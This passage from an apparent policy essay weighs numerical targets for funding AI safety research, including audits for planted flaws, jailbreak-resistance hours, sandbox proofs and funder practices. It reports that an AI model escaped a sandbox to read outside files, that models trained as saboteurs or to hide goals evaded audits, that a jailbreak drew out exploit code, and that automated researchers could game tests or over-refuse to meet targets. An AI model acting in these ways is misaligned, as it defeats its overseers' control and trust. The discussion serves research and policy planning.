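The rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and declines 360. Its guessing rate is 40 out of 400, or 10%. If it then learns the answers to 200 of the questions it declined, it still makes 40 mistakes, but its rate doubles to 40 out of 200, or 20%.

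Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, the net score and the guessing rate give the approximate number of each kind of answer. The next table shows these numbers per 1,000 questions for two leading models.

| Model | Guessing rate | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 54 | 590 | 45 | 365 |
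| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 48 | 650 | 175 | 175 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives more correct answers than Gemini but also almost four times as many wrong ones. A user who checks every answer might prefer Claude, while one who doesn't would be better off with Gemini.

Of the five candidates, this is the easiest to measure well. The firm keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the average scores on public and private questions differed by 0.2 points, which is good evidence that developers haven't been training on the public ones. A funder could set a limit on guessing and require that the share of right answers not fall.

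This target would make a modest mission, though. Gemini 4 Argon already guesses less than 5% of the time, so the other companies may only need to copy what Google did. Meeting the target would improve an ordinary product but tell us little about the risk of catastrophe, because a model that answers "I don't know" when asked for a town's population could still help someone attack a power station.

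### Finding planted flaws

An auditor who searches an ordinary model for hidden problems can't know how many they missed. Researchers get around this by planting known problems in a model and checking the auditor's findings against the list.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of one model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety, and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor found 35.5% of the behaviors through ordinary chat. It found 58.0% with the best tool, which had a helper model write many varied passages for the audited model to continue.

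Two months later, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached 59% in *Introspection Adapters*. They used hundreds of models with known planted behaviors to train an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. The improvement was 6 points over the 53% they report for the best earlier tool, but only 1 point over the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their own best tool.

A target of this kind leaves researchers free to use any method, and outsiders can repeat the test because the models are public. But the result depends heavily on how the flaws were planted. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some by training models on documents that described the behavior, and others by training on examples of it. Averaged across tools, the auditor found 51.3% of the flaws in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. A company could more than double its detection rate by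 choosing the easiest group instead of the hardest.

Real flaws may be even harder to detect because nobody plants them. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviors that the original model already had when they built their add-on. The model described these behaviors in 8% and 10% of its answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers planted the same behaviors afterward. In another model, with 52 planted behaviors that all served one hidden goal, the add-on revealed 16 of the behaviors but never the goal.

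The 59% figure also doesn't account for false alarms, since the auditor can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an auditor that, with one of the prompts tested, rarely recognized when a model had no planted flaw. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden flaw, and an audit catches 90% of flawed models but also raises a false alarm for 10% of sound ones. It would flag 9 flawed models and 99 sound ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false, and developers would soon start to ignore the audit.

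The test closest to real use comes from Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who read the results of an automated audit identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated audit alone caught only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating examples got lost among thousands of other transcripts when it summarized them.

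This is encouraging, but the saboteurs made no effort to hide, and three successes is a small sample. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time. Even a larger test can leave the detection rate uncertain. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports that an AI auditor found 96% of the flaws planted in medical prediction models, which are much simpler than chatbots. The test used only 24 flawed models, so the 95% interval runs from 80% to 99%.

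A better target would be to find 90% of planted flaws while raising false alarms on fewer than 5% of sound models. An outside group would make new models every year, using several ways of planting flaws, and keep them secret until the test. The group would need roughly 140 flawed models to measure a 90% detection rate to within about 5 percentage points.

### A limit on the yearly chance of catastrophe

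Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require any failure likely to destroy an airliner to have a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

Some researchers want similar limits for AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that the risk of human extinction should be below about one in 100 million per year. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies use risk limits to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, but base their decisions mainly on the resulting capability limits, because risk estimates are so unreliable.

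A limit on risk is closer to the real goal than any other candidate, and developers can meet it however they choose, but it is hard to check whether they have. By the rule of three, an airline would need three billion flight hours without a disaster to demonstrate a rate of one disaster per billion flight hours, which would take one plane about 340,000 years of flying. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and sensors, which they know from long experience.

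Nuclear engineers make similar calculations and can check them against the operating record. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and five have had major core meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, a worse rate than the American benchmark.

AI has no such record of catastrophes, and its smaller failures are hard to convert into one. Anthropic reported that one kind of misbehavior occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. Imagine a company whose models produce a billion outputs a year and misbehave in 0.01% of them, or 100,000 times. The chance of a catastrophe then depends on how often one of those cases leads to disaster:

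| Chance that one case leads to catastrophe | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | About 1% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 100 million |

Nobody can measure the figures in the first column, so a company could meet the limit by choosing a more optimistic assumption. An outsider would struggle to prove that assumption wrong.

A limit for each company would also need adjusting as companies enter the market. If ten companies each run a risk of one in 100 million, the combined risk is about one in 10 million.

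### Proofs about software

A computer can check some claims about software with near certainty. A programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the software must do, and a proof that the software satisfies it. A small, trusted program then checks every step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of code matched the specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. AI can now write much of a proof like this, so the labor required is becoming less of an obstacle.

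A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A developer could meet a target for the number of proved programs by writing many such weak specifications.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) applied the idea to AI through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program. Under its original plan, people would write a mathematical model of a system, such as a power grid, and their safety requirements for it. An AI would propose a way to run the grid and prove that the proposal met the requirements, perhaps with a stated limit on the chance of failure. Operators would have to trust the model of the grid and the proof checker, but not the AI.

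In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a specialized AI for this work because commercial AI models were improving quickly. It put more effort into tools for writing mathematical models and checking proofs. The change was sensible, but the hardest part of the original plan remains. A power grid obeys known physical laws, but nobody has an adequate mathematical model of how people will respond to an AI's advice.

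A narrower target could work now. Companies run AI agents inside sandboxes, which are software environments meant to isolate an agent from the rest of a computer. Anthropic reported that during external testing, Claude Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. A funder could set a target that, like a Moon landing, is either achieved or not: proving by a certain date that an agent can't read or change anything outside the sandbox that leading developers use.

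A proof about the sandbox's code would still leave other ways out. Four Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests after a configuration mistake gave them internet access, and such a proof wouldn't have helped unless it also covered the settings.

### Deadlines without a measure

Two of the best-known goals in AI safety had a date but no agreed test of success.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on Superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. The company wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the work.

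OpenAI's definition of success included evidence and arguments that would convince machine learning and safety researchers. That was a reasonable standard for an unsolved scientific problem, but managers could not use it to tell after one year whether the team was a quarter of the way there. The promise of computing power was easier to check in principle, and *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received the computing power it was promised.

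Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year plan. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI continued alignment research without the team that was supposed to meet the July 2027 deadline.

A numerical target might have made the goal less dependent on two people, though it wouldn't have prevented the dispute over resources. SunShot's staff, for example, kept working toward the same price for years after Steven Chu left the Department of Energy in 2013.

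Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the other goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside an AI model. Amodei wanted it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

With 2027 less than a month away, there is little evidence that interpretability has reached this point. Sheshadri and colleagues tested several tools that read or alter a model's internal activity, and all of them did worse overall than the best tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Shenoy and colleagues reported that the best of these interpretability tools found only 44% of the planted flaws, even on a test that ignores false alarms. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 points.

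These results are from early 2026, and researchers have improved the tools since. The auditor was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which sometimes had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. A stronger auditor might do much better with the same tools.

Amodei's goal is vague, but a funder could make it measurable. "Most" could mean 90% of planted flaws, and "reliably" could mean that the tools work on every group of models with few false alarms. This target would be almost the same as the audit target above, except that only interpretability tools would count. That restriction would make sense if the funder wants to develop interpretability, but a funder that just wants to find flaws should accept any method that works.

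### A SunShot-style target, worked through

The time needed to defeat a safeguard is the best candidate for a full comparison with SunShot because it has a unit, a baseline and a government body that can measure it. A target might read, "By the end of 2028, experts will need an average of at least 1,000 hours to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse on any leading commercial model."

The baseline would be the 7 hours from AISI's report, so reaching 1,000 hours would require about a 140-fold increase. SunShot's staff had years of solar prices to work from, but AISI published only two data points. If safeguards kept improving 40-fold every six months, the industry would reach 1,000 hours in about eight months. This extrapolation is too weak to count as a forecast, since the two models may come from different companies.

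SunShot based its price threshold on the cost of competing electricity. For AI safeguards, the closest equivalent is an attacker's best alternative, waiting for a model with similar abilities that anyone can download. AISI noted that these open models were four to eight months behind the best commercial ones, and their users can cheaply remove the safeguards. An expert working 40 hours a week puts in about 1,040 hours in six months, so a lone attacker might as well wait if a safeguard takes that many hours to defeat.

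This gives the number some basis outside the companies' own judgment, but it would also make the target easier just as dangerous abilities became more widely available. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best commercial ones on cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap for biology shrank to three months, the same reasoning would lower the target to about 520 hours.

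A funder could set a separate target for each part of an AI system's defenses, as the department did when it divided its one-dollar target among the module, the inverter and the rest of the plant. It could require the model's own refusals to withstand 300 hours of attack, the systems that screen requests 500 hours, and those that detect suspicious accounts 200 hours. Testers could time each part separately, since OpenAI has already let AISI switch off some of its defenses during tests.

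But the hours can't be added the way dollars can. If one attack gets past all three defenses, the total could be close to 500 hours, the time needed to beat the strongest. If an attack that beats one defense tends to trigger another, the total could be far more than 1,000. So each team could meet its target without anyone knowing whether the whole system had met the main one.

**A limit on refusals.** A company could also reach 1,000 hours by making its model refuse nearly every question about biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this trade-off in cybersecurity. The company trained a new filter that stopped one reported attack more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The target would therefore need a second number, such as a 1% limit on how often the model refuses ordinary biology questions from students and doctors.

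**Measurement.** AISI could run the tests, with the same access to every company's systems. Suppose its experts have the same small chance of success in every hour of work, and success takes an average of H hours. The chance that they fail for T hours in a row is then:

Chance of no success = e^(−T/H)

If H is 1,000, the experts have a 5% chance of working for 3,000 hours without success. AISI would therefore need about 3,000 hours of failed attempts to be reasonably confident that a model had met the target. A team of 20 could do that in just under four weeks. This is feasible once, but AISI would have to repeat it for every new model and every change to the safeguards.

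Safeguards that take AISI's experts an average of 1,000 hours to defeat would give a popular product little protection. If 10,000 people with the same skill each spent six minutes trying, they would put in 1,000 hours and, by the same formula, have a 63% chance of finding an attack. Most people would have much less skill, but once one person published an attack, everyone else could copy it in minutes.

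The target counts only universal jailbreaks as defeats, because these are the most dangerous kind. But in June 2026, a much narrower jailbreak caused more disruption. Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When the U.S. government learned of this, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

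Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Under a cybersecurity version of the target, the model would have had no recorded failures when the government restricted it. The government may have overreacted, but it and the companies had no agreed way to judge how serious the attack was.

Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The level depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

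The scale would help a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it is less useful for judging research. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds a software flaw called Log4Shell. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today the same safeguard failure would get the lowest level, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

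## Does mission-style funding need a single number?

No single measure covers all of AI safety the way SunShot's dollar-per-watt target covered the whole cost of a large solar plant. A funder could still organize a mission around a narrower measure, such as the hours experts need to defeat a safeguard. The funder could also do without an overall number, as some famous programs did.

### What does a number do for a funder?

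Suppose a funder can afford only one of two solar projects. A better mounting rack would almost certainly save 4 cents per watt. A new panel coating would save 6 cents but has only a 50% chance of working, so on average it would save 3 cents. With a price target, the funder can compare them and choose the rack. In AI safety, no similar calculation can compare a proof about a sandbox with a study of why models deceive people.

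A number also makes it easier to end a failing project, because a passing score set in advance leaves less room for excuses.

Legislators may also find a number easier to support, since they can understand 6 cents per kilowatt-hour without knowing what an inverter is. But reaching the target doesn't guarantee more money. Officials later cited the maturity of solar power when they requested no funding for it.

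SunShot's record somewhat weakens the case for a single number. The Department of Energy spent heavily on American factories despite the dollar-per-watt target, and much of the program's discipline came from tests written for individual projects, such as the carbon dioxide turbine.

### Missions without a cost target

The Apollo program had a date and a clear finish, but no cost target, and NASA spent about $25 billion on it.

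NASA also tested the main steps separately. On the Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966, astronauts spent two weeks in space, docked with another spacecraft and worked outside their capsules. Engineers already knew that a Moon mission would need these abilities, so each success brought the landing closer.

One of the numbers NASA tried for Apollo was unhelpful. Trudy Bell and Karl Esch (1989) report in *The Space Shuttle* that General Electric estimated the chance of landing people on the Moon and returning them safely at less than 5%. NASA's leaders feared that such figures would damage the program and stopped using them. Apollo then landed six crews in seven attempts.

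Avoiding numbers later caused trouble for NASA. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. A mission can succeed without a risk estimate, but the people running it may then badly misjudge how safe it is.

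DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has no overall target either. Each of its programs has a manager who usually stays only a few years and sets that program's goals. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, wrote a list of questions that a proposal should answer:

- What are you trying to do, in plain language?
- How do people do it today, and what limits them?
- What is new in your approach, and why might it work?
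- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What are the midterm and final exams?

Only the last question is about a test, and each program can have a different one. The midterm exam for a program on auditing AI models, for example, might be to find 75% of the flaws that another group had planted, with few false alarms. The final exam might be to find flaws that arose by accident and that only the examiners knew about.

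These questions would help a funder end a failing program, but they wouldn't help it choose between a program on audits and one on sandboxes. DARPA leaves that choice to its managers and director, so its method depends on having good people in those jobs.

### Which problems suit a mission?

The economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could reach the Moon couldn't provide good schools for poor children. He thought a lack of political will, which people often blamed, was only part of the answer. In *The Moon and the Ghetto Revisited* (2011), he stressed that human know-how is much stronger in some fields than in others. Rocket engineers had strong theories and could test an engine on a stand. Education researchers had neither advantage, and a teaching method that worked in one school often failed in the next for reasons nobody understood.

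Nelson and the science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz turned this into *Three Rules for Technological Fixes* (2008). Research is likely to solve a social problem if the technology itself contains most of the solution, if people can judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and if there is already a standard technical core to improve. A vaccine passes all three tests, unlike methods of teaching children to read, because it protects a child in much the same way whoever gives the injection.

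Nelson also doubted that Apollo was a good model for climate policy. In *Technology Policy and Global Warming* (2010), he, David Mowery and Ben Martin argued that the government, as the only customer for Apollo and the atomic bomb, could decide when the product was good enough, whereas clean energy needs millions of private customers.

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, is much more optimistic about missions. In *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union* (2018), she recommended that governments choose bold, measurable goals with deadlines, then let many groups try different solutions. One of her examples was 100 carbon-neutral cities in Europe by 2030, and the European Union later adopted a version of it.

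Mazzucato knew Nelson's argument, and in *Mission Economy* (2021) she accepted that social problems are harder than a Moon landing because they also involve politics, regulation and people's behavior. But she saw this as a reason to bring more kinds of people into a mission, and she argued that a clear direction could draw in private investment that wouldn't otherwise happen. She thought know-how was partly a result of missions, while Nelson put more weight on having it at the start.

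Mazzucato and Nelson disagree mainly about what a government should do when nobody yet knows how to solve a problem or measure success. They disagree less about numbers. Mazzucato wanted measurable goals, though not necessarily prices, and Nelson thought a mission needed results that people could agree on.

AI safety research falls between rocketry and education research. Researchers can run an experiment on a model thousands of times, which no education researcher can do with a class. But their results often don't carry over to new situations, as when Anthropic's training on one set of dilemmas failed to improve a model's behavior elsewhere. AI developers, not the funder, are also the customers for safety methods, and they may refuse one that makes their products slower.

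Sarewitz and Nelson's rules are more useful for parts of the field than for the whole. A proof that an agent can't escape a sandbox would meet all three, since the code itself confines the agent, a computer can check the proof, and sandboxes already exist. The broad goal of making AI do what people intend fails the second rule, because there is no agreed way to judge success.

### Who pays for AI safety research?

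The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Much of the increase came through Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which covered 21 research areas, from jailbreaks to the theory of how models learn. Staff starred their favorite areas but set no common target.

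The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with other governments, charities and companies. It received more than 800 applications for its first round and chose 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners include economists studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, and physicists trying to make training more predictable. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

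Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, held an open call in 2026 for research on trustworthy AI. On a smaller scale, the American AI company Thinking Machines offers researchers credits for its training service. Its list of suggested topics is deliberately open-ended (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

| Funder | Total | Size of grants | What applicants have to show |
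|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | £50,000 to £1 million | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and a capable team |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety | $157 million in 2025 | Usually $50,000 to $5 million in its 2025 call | A promising plan, usually in one of the 21 areas |
| Schmidt Sciences | About $10 million in 2025 | Up to $5 million or more in its 2026 call | Fit with its agenda, rigor, impact, feasibility, expertise and value for money |
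| Thinking Machines | No published total | Up to $50,000 in credits | A safety project that the credits would speed up |

The Schmidt figure for 2025 comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a survey of the field based partly on its author's estimates.

None of these funders asks every applicant to improve the same number. Their criteria are closer to Heilmeier's questions. Schmidt Sciences warns that proposals often fail because they don't state what would happen if the project succeeded, or what people would learn if it failed. It also rejects new benchmarks unless there is a good argument that they measure the right thing.

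Some large grants have conditions that aren't necessarily scientific. Resolution, a new organization that will use AI to help with alignment theory, describes its funding in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant is slightly larger than Coefficient Giving's technical safety total for 2025. Resolution will receive $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. A fast-growing organization could meet both conditions without learning much about alignment.

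### Has the lack of a target held the field back?

The lack of a single number hasn't kept AI safety budgets small, at least recently. The bulletin's figures add up to about $540 million for AI safety in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, cover policy as well as technical research, and count some money twice. Even so, the 2026 total is about seven times the solar office's 2014 budget.

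Funders don't list a missing target among the obstacles they describe. Coefficient Giving wrote that by early 2025 technical safety research was limited mainly by money and talent, and no longer by a shortage of useful research approaches. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, it attributes gaps in the field mainly to a lack of promising applications. A recruitment post for its AI teams, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argues that most of the available money is held up because very few people can vet projects.

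A shared number might ease that last shortage, because checking a result takes less expertise than judging a plan. But funders can already move quickly without a shared number. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after they first talked, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. SunShot's faster funding calls took 28 weeks, though they were open competitions with many applicants.

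The Alignment Project has been less steady. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of grants. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar program in 2026 was unlikely, without giving a reason. A target might have helped protect the second round, but there is no evidence that the lack of one ended it.

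Private funding has its own risks, and a research target would not protect a donor's fortune from a fall in share prices. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, wrote that this depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted that Anthropic has since done so and asked how much safety funding would survive a crash in AI companies' value.

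It is less clear whether the lack of a target has made the research worse. Dan Braun, a safety researcher, complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026) that jobs and funding favor unambitious work. Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, replied that ambition had sometimes done harm, and that he thought interpretability research would have gone better if people had been more practical or more careful in claiming progress. An agreed test might have exposed weak claims sooner, but it might also have discouraged the risky projects Braun wanted.

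The funders' silence about targets is only weak evidence that they don't need them, because a funder without a good measure would have trouble noticing that its research was going badly.

Coefficient Giving also has a principled reason to avoid one plan for the whole field. It tries to fund whatever clears its bar for cost-effectiveness, and in its letter it warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" in the funder's own strategy. But in the same letter it praises people who take full responsibility for a problem, and it wants more of its staff to work that way. Anyone who does so needs some way to tell whether the problem is getting smaller.

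### Prizes and advance purchases

Unlike a funder giving ordinary grants, a funder offering a prize can't change its mind about what counts as progress, because it has promised to pay whoever succeeds.

Britain's longitude prize had a clear numerical target, but its other requirements were unclear. In 1714, Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree, or about 30 nautical miles at the equator. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, John Harrison's sea clock was about three times as accurate as required. But the law also required a method that was practicable and useful at sea, and officials wanted proof that other clockmakers could copy the clock. Harrison received half the reward in 1765 and more money from Parliament in 1773, after years of argument.

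DARPA had an easier job with its races for driverless vehicles, because it was clear whether a vehicle had crossed the finish line. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the fastest team to cross a desert course of about 140 miles, and the best vehicle covered just over seven. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course, and a team from Stanford won $2 million.

In an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or that companies make too little of. In 2009, five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers could earn $7 for each early dose and at most $3.50 for later ones, but only if their vaccines met a detailed specification. *Advance Market Commitments* (Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, 2020) credits the resulting vaccination program with saving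 about 700,000 lives. The vaccines were already close to ready, though, so the commitment probably did more to expand production than to advance the science.

Unclear rules make such a promise less valuable. Suppose a government offers $50 million for an AI auditing tool, and a company thinks it has a 20% chance of building one. The prize is worth $10 million to the company on average. If the company also sees a 30% chance that officials will wrongly reject a good tool, the prize is worth only $7 million. Wrongly accepting a useless tool is worse for the government, which would have to pay $50 million for it.

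Some AI safety prizes have relied on judges instead of a numerical target. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to make an AI reveal what it knows. Its researchers judged each proposal by looking for a situation in which it would fail. They received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, mostly in prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, but did not declare the problem solved. This is a cheap way to collect ideas, but companies are unlikely to invest millions in a product if the reward depends on the opinions of a few judges.

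Auditing tools and sandboxes are the best candidates for a purchase commitment because a government could specify what it would buy, such as a tool that finds 90% of planted flaws in secret test models with few false alarms. Nobody could write such a specification for "aligned AI".

### When AI does the research

AI systems are getting good at research, especially where a computer can check the answer. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof and can therefore reject any number of wrong ones.

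AI can also choose experiments well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments in every case. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

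This makes a sound target more valuable, and a bad one more dangerous. Suppose one idea in 1,000 would make models much safer. A human team that tries 20 ideas has a 2% chance of finding at least one like it:

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02

If one idea in 1,000 makes a model safer, an automated system that tries 5,000 ideas has a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. If tricks that exploit a flaw in the test to raise the safety score without making the model safer are equally common, the system has the same chance of finding one of them. A human team testing far fewer ideas would probably never have found that flaw. The system will choose the trick over the real improvement if the trick scores higher.

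A second, separate test would help. Among 5,000 ideas, there would be about five real improvements and five tricks. If the second test catches 90% of the tricks and passes all the real improvements, about five improvements and an average of half a trick would remain. The automated researcher must not see its scores on the second test, or it will learn to exploit that test too.

One reason Resolution gives for automating theory is that theoretical work has more sources of ground truth than "empirical metric climbing", meaning experiments aimed at raising a score. That is true of proofs, but a proof about a simplified model may not apply to a real one. Automation could also shift funding toward questions with checkable answers, because those will show the fastest progress.

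### Three ways to design a program

A funder starting an AI safety mission in 2027 could choose one number, several partial targets, or a first phase devoted to measurement.

| Design | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 1,000 expert hours to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | Simple to explain, and projects are easy to compare | Dangers outside the number get little attention |
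| Partial targets | Separate targets for safeguards, audits and sandboxes | Each team has a test that suits its work | Every team succeeds but the whole system is still unsafe |
| Measurement first | A year of building tests and trying to cheat them | Less money spent chasing a bad target | The tests are out of date when they are ready |

A single number suits a program with a narrow purpose. A government worried mainly about biological weapons could reasonably fund research to make AI safeguards harder to defeat, and judge it by how many hours experts need to defeat them, with a limit on how many questions the model wrongly refuses. The same measure would be a poor target for AI safety research as a whole, because a misaligned model could cause harm without anyone defeating its safeguards.

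Partial targets resemble NASA's Gemini tests, except that nobody has a reliable list of the abilities that would together make AI safe. A funder would still have to decide how much to spend on audits and on sandboxes. It should also pay an independent team to attack complete systems.

A measurement phase would address the problem funders describe most clearly. In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences complains that many tests are brittle or easy to "train to." Open Philanthropy warned in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations that the methods for testing AI weren't mature enough for the decisions governments and companies wanted to base on them. It asked for tests that were hard, relevant to catastrophic risk and likely to predict real performance.

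Measurement research needs its own criterion for success, or it could go on forever. One option is to check whether a test predicts how models behave after release. Researchers would score 20 models before release, seal the scores, and compare them a year later with how often each model misbehaved in monitored use. If the models with the best scores hadn't behaved better than the others, the funder would drop the test. This would work only for common problems, such as deceiving users.

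For the field as a whole, partial targets alongside measurement research look like the best choice. Audits and sandboxes already have usable tests, so researchers there don't need to wait. Waiting would also be risky because tests quickly become too easy. When Epoch AI, a research group, released its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems, and Open Philanthropy cited it as an example of a challenging test. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% by September 2026. A funder would have to keep paying for new tests throughout the mission.
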